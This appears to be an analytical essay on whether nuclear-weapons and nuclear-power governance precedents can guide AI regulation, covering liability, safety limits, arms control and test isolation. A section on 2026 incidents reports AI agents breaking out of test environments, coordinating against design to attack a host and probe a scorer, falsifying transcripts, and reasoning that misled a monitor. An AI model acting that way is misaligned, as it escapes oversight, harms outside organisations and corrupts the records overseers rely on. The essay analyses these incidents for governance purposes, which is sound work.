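The Russian case for Burevestnik rests on Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence. In *Эксперт отметил роль ракеты "Буревестник" в обеспечении стратегического баланса* (Mulko, 2026), Igor Korotchenko, the editor of a Russian defence magazine, argues that interceptors in low orbit will threaten ballistic missiles, so Russia needs a weapon that flies low and is hard to see. Burevestnik could also fly for hours and approach the United States from the south, where American defences are weaker.

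This is partly correct. According to CSIS, ground radar can see a low-flying cruise missile only about 40 kilometres away, which leaves defenders little more than two minutes. Hecla replies that armed forces now shoot down cruise missiles routinely and would not find this one much harder. That is true where they have radars and interceptors, but the United States has a very long border to cover. William Alberque, a former arms control official at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told The War Zone that the missile's radiation would make it easy to track. He also doubted that its range was unlimited, because the engine damages itself as it runs.

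Even if every Burevestnik reached its target, Russia would gain little. It already has enough ballistic missiles to destroy American cities, and CSIS does not expect Golden Dome to stop them all. Burevestnik also takes many hours to reach a target that a ballistic missile can hit in half an hour. It might become valuable as insurance if American defences improved enormously, and Pluto's supporters made the same kind of argument in 1964. But Russia could get much of that protection from conventionally powered cruise missiles launched from submarines, without flying reactors over its own territory.

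Hecla guesses that Russia may have continued because somebody in the nuclear industry won Putin's personal support, or because the missile is a step towards nuclear-powered drones and spacecraft. CSIS sees the missile mainly as a way to frighten the United States. Hecla's first guess suggests that the two countries differed in how they were governed as much as in strategy. American committees could publicly demand a military requirement for Pluto and withhold the money when none appeared, but no Russian body is known to have had that power over a weapon the president had announced himself.

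The United States has no good reason to build its own version of Burevestnik. Doing so would not help to shoot the Russian missile down, and the existing American arsenal already deters its use. Better radar coverage against low-flying missiles would help, and would also work against ordinary ones. A future agreement to ban flights of nuclear-powered missiles would be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention, since amateur analysts with satellite pictures can see the ships and aircraft gather before each test. Burevestnik has still had some effect on American policy. After the October flight, President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons, which may matter more than the missile itself.

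## How far the precedents apply to other technologies, including AI

Many proposals for governing advanced AI borrow from nuclear history. Some would create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Others call for a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project or liability rules based on the Price-Anderson Act. Whether these would work depends on why the originals worked, and the historical programmes ran under conditions that newer technologies may not share.

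### Six conditions behind the historical mechanisms

A single government paid for each programme and was usually the only customer. It could decide what the machine was for, and it could end the work by withholding money, as Congress did with Pluto. Companies now lead AI development. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable machine-learning models built by firms in 2023 and only two built by governments. Governments fund much of the research on dangerous pathogens, but through many agencies in many countries.

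Bombs and reactors also needed scarce materials, above all enriched uranium or plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a parallel in advanced AI chips, which are expensive, easy to count and made by few suppliers. But a finished AI model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. A laboratory can lock up a pathogen sample, but the pathogen can multiply.

Engineers could keep most nuclear tests away from the public, although the aircraft reactors in Idaho released radioactive material into the air and fallout from the Bravo test reached inhabited islands. Pathogen laboratories rely on sealed rooms and filtered air. AI developers rely mainly on software barriers, which failed several times in 2026.

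Engineers could estimate how often some machines would fail, because the Navy ran similar reactors for decades and Sandia could burn and crush weapon parts in tests. Developers replace AI models within months, so one model's safety record may be a poor guide to the next. Every copy of a model also shares its flaws. Laboratories can count infections among their staff, but they cannot use those counts to predict how far a newly altered virus would spread.

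Few civilians wanted what the earlier programmes produced. Cancelling the nuclear-powered bomber hurt contractors and some towns, but nobody else had come to depend on it. Nuclear power was an exception, although Congress had to offer companies protection from liability. AI, by contrast, is already a mass-market product. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that commercial competition would keep driving AI forward even if governments restrained their military competition. Pathogen research has medical value, though few companies depend on its riskiest experiments.

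Most of the possible losses in the precedents were limited in extent. Much of the harm from AI would be too, such as damage to one company's network. But an AI system that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there could spread like a contagious organism, so the harm it caused might not be limited in this way.

The table applies these conditions to the main historical mechanisms. "Partly" means the mechanism could work for some of the risk or within some organisations.

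| Mechanism | Conditions it needs | Advanced AI | Research on dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed requirement | One sponsor | No: many firms sell general-purpose systems | Partly: a funder can demand a stated purpose |
| Cost forecast from past projects | Comparable projects; bounded losses | Partly: works for data centres, not for damage | Partly: works for laboratories, not for outbreaks |
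| Liability cap and indemnity | Bounded losses; estimable failure rates | Partly: works for moderate accidents | Partly: works for organisms that do not spread between people |
| One technical authority | One sponsor or owner that controls the design | Partly: possible inside a firm, absent across the industry | Partly: possible inside an institution |
| Calculated bound on an unknown catastrophe | A physical limit on the loss | No: no theory supplies one | Rarely: only where biology limits spread |
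| Numerical safety criterion | Estimable failure rates | Not yet | Partly: works for containment equipment |
| Strong links and weak links | Parts that engineers can test separately | Partly: works for outer controls, not for the model itself | Yes: filters, airlocks and weakened strains |
| Approval of each use | Few, distinct uses; control of physical inputs | Partly: a release is distinct, its later uses are not | Yes: a funder or regulator can review each experiment |
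| Cancellation | One sponsor; little civilian demand | No: rivals and customers remain | Partly: work may continue in another country |
| Arms control treaty | Scarce inputs that inspectors can count | Partly: inspectors could count chips | No: the same equipment makes vaccines |

Pathogen research meets more of the conditions than AI does, mainly because each experiment happens in one place and needs a funder. It falls short mainly because the possible loss is so large.

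A few methods work without any of the six conditions. Anyone can add the chance that a safety argument is wrong to the risk calculated in that argument. An AI company could also appoint a technical head with a long fixed term and the power to refuse a release. Rickover's incentive would be harder to reproduce, because he expected to answer for a reactor for decades. An AI company may retire a model within a year, and may lose customers if it releases the next one late.

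### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

The fullest survey of this literature is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by the political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025). It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early development of the technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

Only about seven of the works that Hatz discusses concern domestic safety, the area closest to the engineering methods used for reactors and warheads. Hatz finds these works fairly optimistic. They include a proposal for "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below set limits before proceeding. The Drell panel wanted the same burden of proof for nuclear weapons. Optimism is easier to justify about the principle than about meeting numerical limits, since nobody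 yet knows how to show that a frontier AI model has a small probability of failure.

Hatz describes a mathematical model of a technology race by Stafford and colleagues. In the model, investing in safety can increase the total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Walske's limit for weapon accidents had a similar weakness because it did not restrict the number of armed flights.

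Hatz's review covers works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and excludes those that compare the two without closely examining a nuclear case. It is therefore good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but weaker evidence that the analogy is useful, because it would miss a researcher who studied nuclear history, found nothing helpful and wrote about something else.

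Ord describes the history of the bomb's development as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", and warns against using it as a map. It is useful partly for showing how well experts predicted the results. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee estimated that a plant producing uranium for ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants cost more than 40 times as much. The committee's estimate of the size of the explosion was too low by a factor of only about four. The physicists understood the weapon much better than the factory, so a good technical forecast is little reason to trust the cost estimate that comes with it.

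Ord also found that key ideas leaked to the Soviet Union between two months and two years after the Americans or British had them. The Americans also drew attention to a secret by removing it from an official report. The first edition mentioned a problem that can stop a reactor, but the second left it out. Soviet readers compared the two and realised that the missing sentence was important.

Ord concludes that an AI developer cannot plan to build a powerful system first and work on safety afterwards, because rivals would be close behind. Ord admits that the evidence comes mostly from one very successful spy network. But companies also lose ideas to rivals when they publish research or when staff change jobs, so the conclusion does not depend on spies alone.

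### Vermeer's four cases

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the American research institute RAND, compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It finds that governments controlled physical things, such as uranium, much more successfully than knowledge or software. The nuclear model would suit AI best if AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer recommends drawing on the governance of genetic engineering instead.

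Encryption shows how export controls on software can fail and cause harm. The American government tried to limit exports of strong encryption software, but it could not stop the knowledge from spreading. The controls were meant to protect national security, but they made some ordinary communications less safe. Companies made weakened versions for export, which left security holes that researchers were still finding decades later.

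Genetic engineering is the successful precedent. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered microbe might cause cancer. Leading scientists called for a pause on certain experiments. Paul Berg, who was one of them, later said that academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed it. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on rules under which the work could resume.

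That account does not cover secret military laboratories. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus while their government was expanding its hidden biological weapons programme. Asilomar is good evidence that a small, open profession can restrain itself for a short time over a technical danger, but weak evidence that such a pause would bind a military rival.

Later pauses were less successful. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos he had genetically edited in defiance of international warnings and Chinese regulations, and he went to prison. Vermeer notes that many signatories of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI research ignored it themselves, and attributes this partly to the lack of agreement about the danger. Competition seems at least as important, because a company that paused alone would have fallen behind its rivals.

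### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The most ambitious attempt to control nuclear technology came before any arms race had properly begun. In early 1946 a US committee proposed that an international body should control the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, a financier serving as the US negotiator, presented a modified version to the United Nations that June. The Soviet Union replied with its own plan within days, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

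Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. One cause was the order of the plan's steps. The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States could keep making bombs until a late stage. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, observed that the Soviet Union's only two cards in the negotiation were American ignorance of its science and of its uranium. The plan asked the Soviet Union to give up both, after which the United States could still withdraw.

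A deeper obstacle was the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet targets to bomb, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors anyway. Lighter inspections might have missed a secret programme.

American officials also felt little urgency. A Washington joke held that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon, but it tested its first in 1949.

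An AI treaty would face the same trade-off if inspectors had to enter data centres holding military or commercial secrets. Counting chips would reveal fewer secrets than examining the models that run on them. Baker (2023), as summarised by Hatz, argues that this could make AI agreements about as easy to verify as past nuclear ones, provided governments develop the methods in advance. But a chip count would measure a country's computing power without showing how the country uses it.

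Zaidi and Dafoe add a difference that makes agreement on AI harder still. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being valuable, so a country that agreed to stop advancing it might give up much more than one that agreed to stop building bombs.

### The critics and Hatz's reply

Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. Many private firms build AI, and software is easy to copy. They also see no AI equivalent of the line between civilian and military nuclear work, because a system that helps chemists find drugs may also help someone make a poison. Hatz reports another objection, that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima.

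The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes part of this contrast in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She argues that governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons began with a dispute about where that line lay. Governments took more than a decade after the war to found the IAEA. Röhrlich is right that the line looks clearer now than it did then, but the negotiators could at least measure how enriched a batch of uranium was.

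*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects to an "IAEA for AI" mainly because AI capabilities have no measurable quantity equivalent to the nuclear material that inspectors can account for. A new agency might therefore copy the IAEA's structure without the knowledge that makes its inspections meaningful. Nuclear inspectors have missed a great deal even with measurable material. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

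Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being a template. It can provide concepts, such as deterrence, that help researchers describe how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War, and it can warn against repeating mistakes. It can also make bold proposals easier to discuss, since presidents once seriously considered international control.

This reply succeeds against critics who think that any difference makes the comparison worthless. It is less convincing where Hatz suggests that a precedent can serve as a warning without being closely similar to the present case. The Baruch Plan counts against an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead, but only if today's governments would resent such a treaty for roughly the reasons Stalin resented the plan. That seems likely, but it is a claim about similarity and needs evidence. The third use, showing that people once discussed a bold idea,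 needs no similarity, but it does not show that the idea would work.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws on a more successful agreement, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. An AI agreement could similarly offer access in exchange for inspection. That offer would be less attractive where capable models are already free to download. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the best were already free to download.

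### Could developers isolate their tests?

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks on a computer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

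In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was misconfigured and left them connected. In a separate British government test, the testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so that case involved no failure of isolation.

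The nuclear tests had leaked too, but a reactor does not search for a way out. A small gap in a barrier matters much more when the thing behind it is looking for gaps. Suppose each agent had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an opening. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents would find it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

If the agents can also share what they learn, one discovery is enough for all of them.

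A low rate of incidents can mislead. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. The rate was low partly because few runs combined an open connection with a task that led the model outside the test environment. When Anthropic simulated such a situation, its Mythos 5 model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. Walske set separate limits for normal conditions and for accidents, and an AI safety criterion would need the same division.

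The records themselves may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked. Anthropic at first said that its models appeared to have believed they were in a simulation, but after more work it concluded that they had been too ready to dismiss signs that the systems were real. When Anthropic tested one of its newer monitors on the record of its worst case, the monitor failed because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as one where nothing real was at stake. At Goldsboro, too, a single event defeated several protections that looked separate.

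Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing test environments, because the next agents will be more capable. Both are probably right. Better isolation would stop ordinary mistakes, but developers also need models that do not try to get around it. Anthropic's other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in its tests, so a second layer of protection is possible.

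The investigation of OpenAI also shows how far independent review of AI has come. METR's team did not answer to OpenAI's managers and took no payment, although it accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI gave the team more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But there was so much material that the team left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The team spent only six days on site, and OpenAI decided which dates it could study and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators admitted they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

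The Decoder reports that METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents routinely and to let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious. Nuclear power and aviation improved partly by logging and investigating incidents. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that there is less time with AI to learn from one accident before a worse one happens. AI incidents are also harder to define because the harms lack clear categories.

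### Probability limits and vetoes in current rules

Older industries express acceptable risk as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

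AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A company promises to take extra precautions if its model can do something dangerous, such as give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces these thresholds to commitments that 16 developers made at a summit in Seoul. It argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real danger but are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of zero on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers.

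AI developers' capability thresholds resemble the part of the space launch rules that sorts missions by how much radioactive material they carry. That is a sensible way to decide who should review a mission. But the launch rules also limit the probability of a harmful dose, and the developers' thresholds include no equivalent limit.

Some developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline. They choose different baselines, which makes their results hard to compare. If the baseline is the latest model already on the market, risk can grow substantially through increases that each look small. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 10 per cent would multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

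Three American states have begun to regulate the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework and shortens the reporting time to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

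| Rule | Numerical limit on probability | Can an outsider refuse permission? |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons, 1968 | 1 in 1 million per accident | No |
| US space launches, since 2019 | 1 in 100,000 for a dose above 25 rem, as a guideline | Only for Tier III missions and commercial launches |
| British nuclear power | Yes, for the yearly risk of death | Yes, the regulator |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
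| New York's RAISE Act | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No, but auditors must examine the company |
| Developers' own frameworks | Usually capability thresholds instead | No |

SB 53 covers catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it gives no number for the probability, which it describes only as "foreseeable and material". A company that thought the chance was 1 in 100 and one that thought it was 1 in a million could both publish acceptable frameworks. The law's main strength is that it makes a company's promises legally binding, with fines for breaking them, though this also gives companies a reason to promise less.

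The Illinois audits will be a form of independent review, but the auditors will have no technical authority. They will resemble the AEC's reactor safeguards committee, which could give advice but not refuse approval. The GAO's experience with the nuclear aircraft suggests another weakness: auditors can confirm that a company followed its procedures without judging whether those procedures make the product safe.

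Setting a numerical limit in these laws now might achieve little. A limit needs a unit, as Walske discovered with nuclear weapons. If a company's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day, a limit of one disaster in a billion tasks would still allow one disaster every 100 days on average. Regulators would also need a way to check a claimed probability. Legally requiring companies to estimate the probability and defend their estimate to outsiders would be more realistic than a fixed limit, and would at least expose companies that have no estimate.

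The safety case, an existing method, suits that duty. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes a growing effort to apply it to frontier AI. A safety case is easier to transfer than the Navy's statistics because it does not need a long operating record. But somebody must be able to reject a weak one. Britain's nuclear regulator has that power, while the three American laws leave the decision to release a model to the company that built it.

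### Adapting nuclear liability to AI

Liability law makes the company that causes a disaster pay for it, which should encourage care without requiring anyone to approve an AI model beforehand. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes nuclear-style rules for catastrophic AI events. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit, and would have to buy insurance. Victims would not have to prove carelessness.

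*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also considers nuclear energy the closest parallel. It accepts that AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons and compares it with civilian power stations instead. This avoids several of the critics' objections, because private companies run power stations, sell to the public and create risks that no insurer will cover in full.

Placing all liability on one company, as nuclear law does, would have helped after the 2026 incidents. In Anthropic's case, a partner had built the faulty test and Anthropic had supplied the model. Under such a rule, the victims could have claimed from Anthropic without finding out whose mistake it was. The rule suits openly released models less well, because a developer that publishes a model cannot stop strangers from altering it, whereas a nuclear operator controls its reactor.

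Insurers might also improve safety by charging careful companies less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that American nuclear insurers try seriously to price the risk at each reactor site and have been profitable for decades. But their policies cap payouts, so they never had to price the worst accidents. Nuclear insurance is therefore encouraging evidence that insurance could help prevent moderate AI accidents, but only weak evidence that it could help prevent catastrophes.

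*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the layers of cover that European countries use under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability. Private insurance provides at least €700 million, the national government €500 million and the member states together €300 million. These minimums add up to €1.5 billion, about 2 per cent of the damage from the Fukushima accident.

The American system divides about $15 billion of cover among the owners of 95 reactors. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, and if ten had to provide the same amount, each would have to promise $1.5 billion. The largest could afford that, but smaller firms might leave the market or move abroad. A pool of ten would also be more likely to face claims against several members at once if their models shared a flaw.

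*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" under an insurance scheme. Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but a model's part in a cyberattack or fraud may be hard to establish. Lawmakers could limit the scheme to a short list of events, such as unauthorised access by a developer's own agents during testing. That would exclude many harms, but the Price-Anderson Act also covers only one kind of accident and leaves the rest to ordinary law.

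### What a few surviving cases can prove

All these arguments rest on a few cases that were not independent of one another. The AEC took part in most of the American programmes, which ran during a single rivalry. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a sample of one, because a single shock might have changed the result, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. They therefore recommend studying the many smaller decisions within the case, such as how officials reacted to new information. This provides more evidence, though the same few people made many of those decisions.

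Survival distorts the record further. Let r be the chance that a period ends in catastrophe, and f the fraction of historians who would be left afterwards. Among all the historians who might look back on such a period, the share who find that no catastrophe happened is

(1 − r) ÷ [(1 − r) + rf].

If a catastrophe leaves every historian alive, f is 1 and the share of historians who find no catastrophe in their past is 1 − r. That finding is then almost twice as likely if the risk is 1 per cent as it is if the risk is 50 per cent. If only a tenth of historians survive, the shares become 99.9 per cent and 91 per cent, so the finding is only 1.1 times as likely at the lower risk. If nobody survives, it is equally likely at either risk. Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way, but the calculation is a good reason not to treat the peaceful end of the Cold War as proof that its weapons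 were well governed.

Hindsight is a subtler problem, because people remember the forecasts that turned out strikingly right or wrong. The Lexington report now looks wise because the nuclear aircraft failed, and Groves looks foolish because the Soviet bomb came sooner than he predicted, but each forecast was one of many. Hindsight may also influence the judgement that a failed negotiation was "overdetermined", since a historian who knows that it failed will find causes. A fairer way to judge forecasters is to collect all their predictions, as Ord does for the MAUD committee, and count the misses as well as the hits.

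People who want a particular AI policy can also choose precedents that support it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is unusually open about how it chose its precedents. It relies mainly on nuclear ones because they involve comparable dangers and are familiar to AI researchers, and because adding chemical weapons or telecommunications would "fragment our argument". Familiarity makes an argument easier to follow but does not affect whether the comparison is sound.

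Counting the famous precedents would not show how likely it is that a present-day rival is really racing, because each became famous when the truth turned out to be a surprise. Advocates of racing cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a determined government can reach a dangerous technology first. They can add the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was real, very large and hidden for years. Advocates of slowing down reply that Germany, the rival that had prompted the Manhattan Project, gave up on a full-scale bomb project in 1942. They can also cite the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet nuclear-powered bomber that never existed.
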